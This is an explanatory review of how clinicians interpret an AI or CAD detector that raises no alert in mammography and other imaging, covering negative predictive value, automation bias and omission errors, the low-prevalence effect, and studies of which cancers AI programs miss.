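# When the AI raises no alert: how clinicians read a silent detector, and what it does to their checking

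## What a silent detector tells a clinician, and what it does not

An AI detector in medicine is software that searches a scan, a health record or a stream of bedside measurements for signs of disease, and alerts a clinician when it finds any. Because detectors miss some signs of disease, the clinician still has to check every case, including the silent ones, where the software raises no alert. How well that check works depends partly on whether clinicians treat the silence as no information or as evidence that the patient is healthy.

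*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) describes a British breast-screening case in which the software placed no mark on the mammogram (breast X-ray) of a woman with cancer. None of the 20 clinicians who read the film with the software's output recalled her for further tests, but six of 19 similar clinicians who read it without the software did. Six senior readers later looked at the film again, knowing where the cancer was, and at least half of them expected few or no colleagues to act on it. So this was a very hard film, and most of the clinicians without the software did not recall her either.

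### Detectors and the forms of silence

The software in that study was a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool, as the systems that came before today's AI are usually called. A CAD tool places marks, or prompts, on spots that might be cancer and leaves the judgement to the reader. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the intended routine, in which the reader interprets the film as usual, then switches on the prompts, looks for anything overlooked, and revises the first assessment if necessary. A missing prompt is not meant to change that assessment, and the 1998 labelling of one device warned that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" that the device had failed to mark.

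Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a detector or reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they correctly pass. A diseased case passed as healthy is a false negative. A reader catches a cancer by recalling the patient, while a CAD tool catches it by putting a prompt on the right spot. When the detector is silent, the clinician needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease anyway. This is the false omission rate, the share of cases passed by the detector that are diseased, and neither sensitivity nor specificity measures it. Product literature tends to use the negative predictive value instead, which is one minus the false omission rate.

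A detector can be silent in several ways, which put the clinician in different positions. It may place no prompt on the film, or it may prompt the wrong place, alerting the clinician to the patient but not to her cancer. Misplaced attention is hard to count because a reader may recall a woman who has cancer on the basis of some other spot, and a study that scores only the recall decision will count that recall as correct. When Alberdi and colleagues examined 5,839 reading reports on 59 cancer cases, they found that about 13.5% of recalls were based on a spot that was not the cancer, with or without CAD.

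Newer systems also produce low risk scores and written results such as "no findings". In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) group these outputs with the missing alert and coin the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of taking them as reassurance. A written "normal" is closer to a colleague's opinion than to a blank film, so clinicians might give it more weight. What counts as a low score depends on the operating threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert. If the screen shows only alerts, a patient just under the threshold looks the same as one near zero. On a hospital ward, silence can mean that nothing happens at all. If a program that monitors for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) never sounds an alarm, no one has an occasion to disagree with it.

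### How much evidence a silence carries

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. That rate, six per 1,000, is higher than the three or four per 1,000 that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives for North America. Suppose also that the AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the case | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
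| AI is silent | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |
| All women | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

Before the AI runs, a woman's risk of cancer is 60 in 10,000, or 1 in 167. If the AI raises no alert, her risk falls to 6 in 8,952, about 1 in 1,500. By Bayes' rule, the odds of cancer after a silent result are the earlier odds multiplied by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which here is 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth. Silence is therefore useful information, but a reader who treats it as proof that a woman is healthy will send home six of the 60 women with cancer.

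The negative predictive value in this example is 99.93%, but most of that comes from the rarity of the disease. Labeling all 10,000 women healthy without any test would score 99.4%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, gives a real example from one emergency department. The AI had a negative predictive value of 99.7% for pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, but only 4 of 346 chest X-rays showed the condition, and the AI caught three of them. Labeling every chest X-ray clear would have scored 98.8%. The AI was more sensitive to fractures, at 87.5%, but fractures were also much more common, appearing in 48 of 261 bone X-rays. As a result, about 3% of the bone X-rays with no alert showed a fracture, while only 0.3% of the chest X-rays with no alert showed a pneumothorax.

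A silent detector is less reassuring where disease is more common. Disease shows on 1% to 20% of chest X-rays, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. With the 90/90 detector from the table, an X-ray that raises no alert still carries a risk of disease of about 1 in 900 when prevalence is 1%, and about 1 in 37 when it is 20%.

Older CAD tools put prompts on most healthy films too. In the test sets of the British trial that came before the 2004 study, they left only 23% to 41% of healthy cases unmarked. If a tool leaves 30% unmarked and sensitivity remains 90%, a prompt raises a woman's risk only from 1 in 167 to 1 in 130, while the absence of a prompt lowers it to about 1 in 500. These figures support the suggestion Alberdi and colleagues made in 2004 that, with such a tool, the absence of a prompt may be more informative than its presence.

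These figures are all averages over silent cases, and they can badly mislead a reader who has already noticed something. Suppose she puts the chance that a particular spot is cancer at 20%. A ninefold cut in the odds brings that down to about 3%, still some 40 times the average risk on a silent film. Even 3% is too low if the software tends to miss spots of that kind. If its sensitivity for them is 50%, the chance falls only to 12%. Alberdi and colleagues' reanalysis of the British trial gives reason to expect this pattern. They found that the CAD tool failed on most of the cancers that readers missed unaided, so its silence is weakest as evidence on the hard films, where a reader would most like help.

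### Reliance, and why it can be sensible

Research on warning systems distinguishes the response to an alert from the response to its absence. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), students did a sorting task, modelled on the control of a production plant, with the help of an on/off warning indicator. The results suggested to Meyer that trust in a warning has two dimensions: compliance, which is acting when the warning comes on, and reliance, which is behaving as if all is well while it stays off. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, analysed how people ought to respond. Compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the chance that an alert is genuine, and reliance on the negative predictive value.

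The two values can differ widely for a single product. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes an approved detector of pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. Where 3% of patients have an unsuspected clot, 63% of its alerts are false, but only about 1 in 500 cases without an alert has a clot. A clinician who works with this tool will find that its alerts are often wrong and its silences almost never are, and she can reasonably learn from that.

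Limited time is another reason to give silent cases less attention. If a careful look takes a minute, the 1,048 flagged women in the screening example need about 17 hours, with one cancer per 19 minutes. The silent cases need 149 hours, with one cancer per 25 hours. Few people would divide their attention evenly between the two groups. In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) call this "normative reliance", because the reader has correctly learned that no prompt usually means no cancer. They dislike the more common word, "complacency", because it blames a person for what may be a sound response to the tool. But what is sensible for a busy reader need not suit the screening programme, which pays for a human check on silent cases in order to find the six cancers among them. A reader who treats the lack of a prompt as proof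 that there is no cancer will miss all six.

It is also unclear whether people's reliance on a silent detector matches how often its silence is correct. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) showed 60 students blurred grids of nine digits for two seconds each and asked whether a 3 was among them. A cue beforehand was red for "threat" or green for "no threat". The researchers measured reliance as how much less willing students were to report a 3 after a green cue than after no cue. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, and only the accuracy of the red cues differed. Students whose red cues were right 95% of the time relied on the green cues. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, the false alarms stopped students from relying on green cues at all, even though the green cues were just as accurate. Students in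 every group would have done better by always following the cues.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who use a tool with many false prompts learn to trust it when it gives no prompt. But the student task differed from screening in ways that could affect the result. Half of the grids contained a target, and the students learned after every trial whether they had been right. A mammogram reader rarely sees cancer and may not hear of a miss until years later, if ever. It is still unknown whether false alarms make clinicians rely on a tool more or less.

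### Omission errors in the cockpit and the laboratory

The first evidence that an aid's silence could make people worse at a task came from aviation. After studying pilots in a simulated flight, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The pilots followed wrong advice (errors of commission) and failed to act on problems because the aid had not pointed them out (errors of omission).

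Skitka, in *Automation*, a report on work for NASA, tested whether omission errors are ordinary lapses that would happen without an automated aid. In a simplified flight task, 80 undergraduates tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button at each of 100 events. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid, and were told that it could fail but that the gauges and map never did. Both groups could see the gauges. On the six events where the aid stayed silent, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18.

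The students who used the aid relied on it even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it gave notice of 81% of events, when it gave notice of 94%. Parasuraman and Manzey, reviewing this literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They gave attention the central role and said that complacency appears when several tasks compete for it.

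A student could have caught the aid's mistake by glancing at the gauge. A mammogram is less definite than a gauge reading, so a detector's silence can do harm in a second way.

### Two routes to a missed cancer

The first way is that a reader who sees no prompts searches the film less thoroughly, stops early, and never notices the cancer. The second is an error of interpretation. The reader notices a suspicious spot, cannot decide about it, and takes the missing prompt as a reason to dismiss it. Alberdi and colleagues recount in their handbook chapter that observers have seen readers working with CAD use an absent prompt this way. The old warning label addresses only this second problem, because it is an instruction not to drop a finding the reader has already made.

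Clinicians can also read films differently before any output appears. A reader who knows that prompts are coming may pass a borderline film at first sight and wait to see whether the software marks anything. If it doesn't, she never recalls the patient, though she has broken no rule and has not changed her mind.

Error counts alone rarely separate these explanations. In the reanalysis of the British trial, readers were less likely to detect an unprompted cancer, or to consider it malignant, with CAD than without it, which fits either explanation. A reader can also miss a cancer without relying on the tool. Alberdi and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that working through false prompts takes time and effort, so even a reader who does not trust the tool may search less. The distinction matters for remedies. Making readers record a decision before they see the output should keep a silent detector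 from cutting the first search short. It would do little about a reader who has already raised her threshold because she knows a second opinion is coming, and the extra step adds to her time pressure.

### Rare targets

Even without a detector, people miss rare things more often than common ones, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when the target appeared on 50% of trials, 16% when it appeared on 10%, and 30% when it appeared on 1%.

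Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 films in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. Prevalence was not the only difference, because the readers knew that the laboratory session was a study. But Evans and colleagues argue, plausibly, that people should try harder with what they believe are real patients, which would have lowered the miss rate in the clinic.

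Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list three reasons searchers are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare: they give up sooner, they want stronger evidence before they call something a target, and features of the target guide their attention less well. The first two closely resemble the two routes to a miss, so rarity can produce both without software. The effect persisted when people were forced to wait before answering and when they were shown which parts of the display they had yet to look at. Scattering extra trials with known targets through the task did help in experiments with students, but the benefit depended on how closely those targets resembled the real ones. That is a serious limitation for a disease as varied in appearance as breast cancer.

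A detector makes disease even rarer among the cases it passes. In the worked example, cancer falls from 0.6% of all women to 0.07% of the silent cases. If a reader sees the AI's output before she reads, this rarity might make her miss a larger share of the cancers in those cases, even if she distrusts the AI completely. Nobody knows how large the effect is. Evans and colleagues thought a rise from 0.3% to 1% was too small to matter, and this fall may not matter much either. The effect of rarity matters more for experiments, where researchers commonly use enriched test sets, with far more disease than ordinary practice, because a realistic set would need thousands of normal films. Readers in these experiments probably miss a smaller share of cancers than they would at work.

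### When the aid finds more than it loses

An aid can make readers worse on silent cases and still be worth having. Let s be the AI's sensitivity, so that it flags a share s of all cancers and is silent on the remaining 1 − s. Let g be the gain in the reader's detection rate on flagged cancers when she has the aid, and d the drop on silent ones. Her overall sensitivity then changes by

s × g − (1 − s) × d

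and the aid finds more cancers only if s × g is greater than (1 − s) × d. With s = 0.9 and a drop of 30 percentage points, the gain has to exceed 3.3 points. In the screening example, a 30-point drop on six silent cancers loses 1.8 of them, and a 3.3-point gain on the 54 flagged ones wins 1.8 back.

That gain is easily within reach for a reader who misses one flagged cancer in five, but impossible for one who already finds 97% of them, since she has only 3 points left to gain. The reanalysis of the British data by Alberdi and colleagues points the same way, with CAD tending to help the less sensitive readers on easier cancers and harm the most sensitive readers on difficult ones. The required gain also rises quickly as the detector gets worse. At a sensitivity of 70%, offsetting the same 30-point drop takes a gain of almost 13 points. In a test set where the AI misses two cancers out of three,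 it takes 60. An experiment with such a test set can measure d, but an overall loss in it is no evidence of an overall loss in practice.

In Skitka's study, students with the aid got about five more responses right overall than students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, but about two fewer on the six events where it was silent and about four fewer on the six where it gave a wrong instruction.

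The formula gives every cancer equal weight and leaves out the healthy women a reader recalls unnecessarily. It also doesn't show that some patients lose while others gain. At the break-even point in the screening example, the reader finds as many cancers as before, but she misses about two women whose disease she would have caught unaided and catches about two others instead. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues noted that the losses could fall mainly on patients of a particular age or ethnic group, even while the average patient's risk goes down.

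## The cancers that mammography AI passes over

The harm from relying on the AI when it raises no alert depends on how many cancers a careful reader would find that the AI misses. Some breast cancers don't show on a mammogram at all, and others look suspicious only to someone who already knows where they are. Relying on the AI does no harm in these cases, because the reader would have missed the cancer too.

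### Missed cancers that radiologists could see

In a study published in *Radiology* in June 2025, Ok Hee Woo and colleagues in South Korea ran a commercial program, Lunit Insight MMG, on the mammograms of 1,082 women with invasive breast cancer, which is cancer that has grown into the surrounding tissue. The women had 1,097 such cancers, all diagnosed between 2014 and 2020. Yee reports in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* that the program missed 154 of them, or 14%. Woo's team counted a cancer as missed unless the program marked its precise location.

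Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the program had missed, judged 95 of the 154 (62%) suspicious enough to act on. One was in a 42-year-old woman without symptoms. Her mammogram showed an irregular mass with spiky edges, about 1.1 cm across, which all three radiologists found suspicious. The program gave it a low score and did not mark it.

Readers who knew about the misses then judged the likely reasons for them. They attributed 56 of the 95 to dense tissue lying over the tumour, 22 to a position outside the main glandular area, 12 to architectural distortion (tissue that looks pulled out of shape, often without an obvious lump) and 5 to faint, shapeless specks of calcium. According to Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers*, the most common places outside the glandular area were the layer of fat behind it and the area under the nipple.

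Hall (2025) reports in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* that the women whose cancers the program missed were younger on average than those whose cancers it caught (49.7 against 55.1 years). More of their tumours were 2 cm or smaller (82% against 61%), and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes (18% against 31%). A delay probably matters less for these cancers than for the average one, but nearly one in five had already spread to the lymph nodes.

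The 62% figure may overstate how many of these cancers radiologists would catch in practice. Every woman in the set had cancer, and the radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues missed far fewer cancers in a laboratory session than in the clinic. Sung Eun Song, one of Woo's co-authors, said in the Radiological Society of North America's article *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* that radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the program missed. She may have meant the original readings, or the 38% that the three reviewers did not find suspicious enough.

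The 14% is also hard to apply to ordinary screening. More than 70% of the women had dense breasts, which makes cancers harder to find, but over 40% of the cancers were in the highest category of suspicion, which makes them easier to find. Because the study included no healthy women, it cannot show how often cancer is present when the AI raises no alert.

### Why a miss rate needs a threshold

The share of cancers a detector misses depends on its operating threshold, and a detector set to flag every mammogram would miss none. A miss rate therefore describes a detector at only one setting.

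*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations. Five of the studies reported misses at comparable thresholds, all for Transpara, a program that scores each examination on a scale up to 10. In a Danish study with the threshold at 5, Transpara missed 105 cancers in 114,421 examinations. In a Norwegian study of the same version with the threshold at 9, it missed 212 in 122,969.

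Zeng and colleagues expressed misses as a share of all examinations, and their pooled estimates range from 0.02% at a threshold of 3 to 0.12% at a threshold of 9. These percentages are small mainly because few women have cancer. As a share of cancers, Transpara missed 9% in the Danish study and 22% in the Norwegian one. The Danish study's lower threshold also led the program to flag 37% of all examinations unnecessarily, against 9% in the Norwegian study. The risk of cancer after a silent result differed much less than the miss rate, at about 1 in 680 in Denmark and 1 in 520 in Norway, because the higher threshold also left many more healthy women unflagged.

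The share of cancers that Lunit's program misses also depends on the threshold. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran it on 249,402 Danish examinations. They set the threshold at about 80 out of 100 to match the sensitivity of the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, and the program missed 36% of all cancers. Chang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Breast Cancers Detected and Missed by AI-CAD*, analysed a Korean trial that used the same version with a threshold of 10. There the program missed only 10% of cancers.

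The threshold explains only part of that gap, because Kühl and colleagues counted cancers that appeared within two years of the mammogram, while Chang and colleagues followed the women for only one. Cancers that appear after a negative screen and before the next one is due are called interval cancers, and counting more of them makes any reader's results look worse. Yet even among the cancers that the Danish radiologists had found at screening, the program missed 21%.

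### Findable cancers in a million examinations

The largest set of silent cases comes from Norway, where two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a program called Vara on just over a million examinations from 2004 to 2021. They ran it after the original readings, so its scores could not have influenced them. They then checked how many of the 7,789 cancers were among the lowest-scoring examinations, using several thresholds.

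| Share of examinations on which the AI is silent | Cancers among them | Found by radiologists at screening | Interval cancers | Silent examinations per cancer found by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,539 | 423 | 1,116 | 2,200 |
| 80% | 1,038 | 200 | 838 | 4,100 |
| 70% | 732 | 107 | 625 | 6,700 |
| 50% | 363 | 21 | 342 | 24,000 |

Radiologists do find cancers in examinations that the AI does not flag, though the number falls steeply as the threshold is lowered. At a low enough threshold, a human check of these examinations may find no cancers. In a Spanish study of 15,987 examinations that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, Transpara missed 13 cancers at a threshold of 7. All 13 were interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found at screening either.

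Some of the 107 cancers in the silent 70% were not subtle. The Norwegian radiologists score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and both of them gave 12 of the 107 a score of 3 or more. But for 40 others, one radiologist gave a 1 and the other gave a 2 ("probably benign"), the lowest score that sends a case to discussion. These cancers are the most at risk if readers take the AI's silence as reassurance. A reader who became only slightly less willing to call a spot suspicious would miss many of them, even if she searched every mammogram as thoroughly as before.

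The figure of 107 is also a minimum, since a more careful reader might have found some of the interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewers found abnormalities on the earlier mammogram in 31% of interval cancers from a Swiss programme. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms. They classed 17% as plainly missed and 22% as showing small but significant signs, and could see nothing in 41%.

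If the Swiss figure held for the 625 interval cancers in the 70% of Norwegian mammograms that raised no AI alert, about 190 of them would have been visible, bringing the number that could have been found to roughly 300 of the 732. That estimate is probably too high, because the reviewers knew that each woman had developed cancer, and because interval cancers on mammograms with low AI scores are likely to be less visible than average.

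### How far human and AI misses overlap

If a reader finds 80% of all cancers and her misses are independent of the AI's, she also finds 80% of the cancers in silent cases, and checking those cases is well worth it. If she misses every cancer that the AI misses, she finds none by checking. The overlap between her misses and the AI's also limits the harm from the AI's silence, because the drop d in the break-even formula cannot be larger than the share of cancers in silent cases that she finds without the aid.

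In the Danish data, the first reader found 1,291 of the 2,033 cancers and the AI found 1,292. Kühl and colleagues report that the two disagreed on 23% of the cancers, which implies that each found about 230 that the other missed. The reader therefore caught about 82% of the cancers that the AI flagged but only about 31% of the 741 that it missed. If the reader's misses had been unrelated to the AI's, the reader would have caught about 470 of the 741, twice as many.

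A German study found less overlap between the cancers missed by AI and those missed by radiologists. In Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each of 15,356 mammograms without seeing the score from Transpara, the AI program. With the alert threshold set at a score of 10, Transpara missed 13 of 115 cancers. Eight of the 13 had a score of 9, and one was in the left breast of a woman whose score of 10 came from a spot in the right. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type. On average, a single reader would have found 8.5 of the 13.

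| | Later cancers counted for | Humans found, of cancers the AI missed | Humans found, of cancers the AI flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovda and colleagues, AI silent on 70% | Two years | 107 of 732 (15%) | 83% |
| Hovda and colleagues, AI silent on 90% | Two years | 423 of 1,539 (27%) | 89% |
| Kühl and colleagues | Two years | About 230 of 741 (31%) | About 82% |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Not counted | 8.5 of 13 (65%) | 77% |
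| Chang and colleagues | One year | 12 of 15 (80%) | 96% |

In every row people did worse on the cancers that the AI missed, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which cancers a study counts. Lehnen and colleagues knew of a cancer only if a radiologist or the AI had flagged it, so their figures leave out any cancer that both missed. Longer follow-up and other types of imaging bring those cancers into the count. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 cancers, nearly half of which doctors found only by other means, such as ultrasound or MRI. The AI missed 183 of the 454, and radiologists reading the mammograms had found 38 of those 183, or 21%.

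At these rates, a reader would find between one and five of the six cancers among the silent cases in the earlier screening example. The low end is more believable as a share of all the cancers, because the studies with two years of follow-up are much larger and leave out fewer cancers. But many of the additional cancers these studies count were invisible at the time, so relying on the AI can make a reader miss only the smaller group that she would have found herself.

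The overlap is incomplete partly because readers can have information the AI lacks. Yee reports in *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* that Chang's team blamed some of the program's misses on its failure to consider a woman's earlier mammograms. A radiologist can compare the new film with the old ones and notice a change in something that would look harmless on the new film alone.

### Which cancers each side misses

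van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked directly at cancers on which the two sides disagreed. They started from 1,829 mammograms that radiologists had read in earlier studies, and ran Lunit's program on them with a threshold of 10. They selected 15 cancers that the program had missed and at least one radiologist had caught, and 11 that the program had caught and at least one radiologist had missed. Fourteen radiologists then examined all 26 without knowing which side had missed which.

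The cancers that the AI missed were much smaller than those the humans missed, with a median size of 9 mm against 21 mm. The radiologists also rated them "very likely" malignant less often, in 20% of readings against 33%, though that difference was well within chance. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people more often overlooked a visible cancer, while the AI more often gave a cancer too low a score.

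Ten of the 11 human misses came from a single centre in Padua, so the comparison may reflect that centre as much as radiologists in general. The study also left out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so it cannot measure how often their misses overlap. The result for the 15 AI misses is more useful. At least one radiologist had caught each of these cancers before, yet the 14 new readers, who knew that the cases were probably difficult, were rarely confident that they were looking at cancer. Whether a human check catches such a cancer may depend a good deal on who reads the mammogram.

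Small size recurs among the missed cancers in most of the other studies. In Denmark, Lunit's program found 62% of tumours up to 10 mm, compared with 69% for the first reader, but it found more of the tumours of 21 to 50 mm, 56% against 46%. Other features of the missed cancers vary by product. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the French program Breast-SlimView missed eight of 95 cancers, and that none of the eight appeared as an asymmetry, a difference in density between the breasts. In Norway, asymmetry was the most common appearance, at 35%, among the invasive cancers that radiologists found but Vara scored low.

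This makes it hard to teach readers where to distrust the AI when it raises no alert. In her RSNA interview, Song advised radiologists to look at the AI's output first and then re-examine the areas where her study found misses, including dense tissue and distortions. That advice is reasonable for users of the program she studied, but in the German study another program, Transpara, found 33 of the 36 cancers that appeared as distortions, while an average radiologist found 24. The samples are small, but a radiologist who switched from one program to the other could end up re-examining the wrong areas.

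## The 2004 British experiment with unmarked mammograms

A detector's misses lead to extra missed cancers only if readers who see its output become less likely to find those cancers themselves. Early evidence that this happens came from a British trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) that had found no overall effect. Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) report in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity of screening* that 50 film readers from five screening centres each judged 180 mammograms twice, once with marks from R2 ImageChecker and once without. Thirty of the readers were radiologists, and the rest were radiographers and breast clinicians. One aim was to learn whether CAD would let radiographers and breast clinicians replace a radiologist as the second reader.

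Sixty of the women had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers, and the other 20 were interval cancers that a panel had judged visible on the earlier film. Readers recalled about three quarters of the 60 with or without CAD, and their specificity hardly changed. Taylor and colleagues then tried a second set of 120 films that favoured the software. It had 44 cancers, each of which a reader had previously missed, and the researchers gave preference to cancers that CAD marked. Average sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81%, just short of statistical significance.

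The readers may have ignored the marks. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, tested this by splitting the trial's results according to what CAD had done with each film. Without CAD, the readers missed a cancer in 741 of 2,994 decisions, and 314 of those misses were on cancers that CAD marked correctly. With CAD, their sensitivity rose by half a percentage point, but it would have risen by 10.5 points if they had acted on every correct mark and lost nothing elsewhere.

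With CAD, the readers' miss rate fell from 14.0% to 12.4% on the cancers it marked correctly and rose from 57.1% to 59.4% on those it did not. CAD marked 45 of the 60 cancers correctly, so by the break-even formula the gain added 1.2 percentage points to overall sensitivity and the loss subtracted 0.6. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The most notable change was among healthy women whose films had no marks, where the rate of unnecessary recalls fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. The absence of marks seemed to reassure readers, which was justified for these women because they had no cancer.

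### A test set full of misses

Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton, at City University in London, wanted to know how often a reader fails when the software has also failed. They treated the reader and the software as two components of one system, as a reliability engineer would. The trial had only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, which was too few, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases from the manufacturer's collection. Thirty of the women had cancer. CAD had marked 10 of these cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on the films of 11 others, and left the remaining nine films unmarked.

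The researchers tried to hide how badly CAD would do on the new films. They kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to the 11 to 13 in each of the trial's three sets, and did not tell the readers to expect more misses. Twenty readers from the trial judged the new films with CAD, under the same instructions as before, and recalled 52% of the cancers. Readers using CAD in the trial had recalled 76%.

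A figure this low could mean either that CAD had misled people or that the films were unusually hard. Alberdi and colleagues had not planned a comparison with unaided readers, but to find out which explanation was right, they asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without CAD. That group recalled 68% of the cancers.

| Type of film | Number of films | Recalled with CAD | Recalled without CAD |
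|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 12 | 8% | 13% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 18 | 6% | 12% |

The films were hard, and even the unaided readers missed almost a third of the cancers. But difficulty cannot explain why the readers with CAD did so much worse on the same films. The gap was widest, at 25 percentage points, on the nine unmarked cancers. Only one of those nine cases led a majority of the readers with CAD (16 of 20) to recall the woman. In two other cases, none of the 20 recalled her, though some of the unaided readers did.

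To see how much of this came from cancers that nobody could have found, Alberdi and colleagues showed the 30 cancer films again to six of the most experienced readers from the unaided group and told them where each cancer was. From their answers, the researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Four of the six were on unmarked films. Without the six, readers with CAD recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%. Across all 24 remaining cancers, the figures were 61% and 73%.

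"Invisible" may be too strong for the six excluded cancers. Judging by the published averages, unaided readers recalled these cases in close to half of their decisions, and readers with CAD in under a fifth. Some of the cancers may have been faintly visible, in which case excluding them makes the effect of CAD look smaller than it was. Or readers may have recalled the women because of some other spot, as happened in about one in seven or eight recalls in the trial. The exclusion leaves only five unmarked cancers, a small sample of those a detector might miss.

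### What "no mark" had been worth

During the trial, the readers with CAD had learned how the software behaved. In each of the trial's sets of 60 films, CAD left one or two cancers and between six and 11 healthy films unmarked, so an unmarked film had between a 1 in 12 and a 1 in 4 chance of showing cancer. A third of the women in those sets had cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked films, or 1 in 3, showed cancer.

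Part of that increase came from the larger number of cancers. At the midpoint of the trial's ranges, the absence of marks cut the odds of cancer almost threefold, from 1:2 to about 1:6. In the new set it only halved them, from even odds to 1:2. The absence of marks was still evidence of health, but weaker than before. A reader who passed every unmarked film in the new set would have been wrong on a third of them.

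The readers seem not to have adjusted. On average, those with CAD recalled about three of the 27 unmarked films, and those without it recalled about six. Those with CAD recalled 6% of the healthy women whose films were unmarked, compared with 9.7% for readers with CAD in the trial. The films were different, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that readers had become warier of unmarked films.

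A questionnaire afterwards supports this, although only 10 of the 20 readers filled it in. Four of the 10 thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, although it had missed two thirds of them, compared with about 30% in the trial. Eight thought the films were at least as easy as before. Five found the marks more useful than in the trial because there were fewer distracting ones. Readers who judge the software by how many pointless marks it makes could easily mistake a less sensitive program for a better one.

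Experience alone may not correct the habit, because readers can spot and dismiss a false mark immediately but usually can't tell when both they and the software have missed a cancer.

### What the readers were doing

Alberdi and colleagues offered both explanations set out earlier, that readers cut their search short and that they dismissed a suspicious spot because CAD had not marked it. Their 2005 paper has direct evidence for the second. Observers spent about a month in total watching readers in the trial and in everyday screening, and asked them to think aloud. Some readers used a missing mark as a reason not to recall a woman. Marks could also lead to a recall. One reader, looking at dense breast tissue, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" but that she would now probably recall the patient.

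The readers also formed an idea of how the software worked, and often remarked that they had expected it to mark a particular spot. They complained that it missed obvious things, yet some of them still gave weight to the absence of a mark. In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues suggested that people may rely on a tool they distrust when a case is very uncertain and they have little else to go on. A subtle cancer on a screening film would fit that description quite well.

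The 2005 paper reported no evidence for the first explanation, a shortened search, from either the trial or the follow-up. Records of which patients each reader recalled could hardly have provided any, because they don't show where the reader looked. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, came a little closer by examining the paper forms on which the trial's readers had drawn each spot that caught their attention. They studied the 45 cancer cases that at least one reader had missed. An expert had identified 82 separate signs of cancer on those films, and CAD had correctly marked 48 of them.

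When readers used CAD, they drew the other 34 signs 4.7 percentage points less often and rated them suspicious 3.7 percentage points less often. The drop in drawing hints that they searched less, since readers who noticed the signs as often but found them less suspicious might still have drawn them and given them low suspicion scores. This evidence is weak, because a reader who looks at a sign and dismisses it may not bother to draw it.

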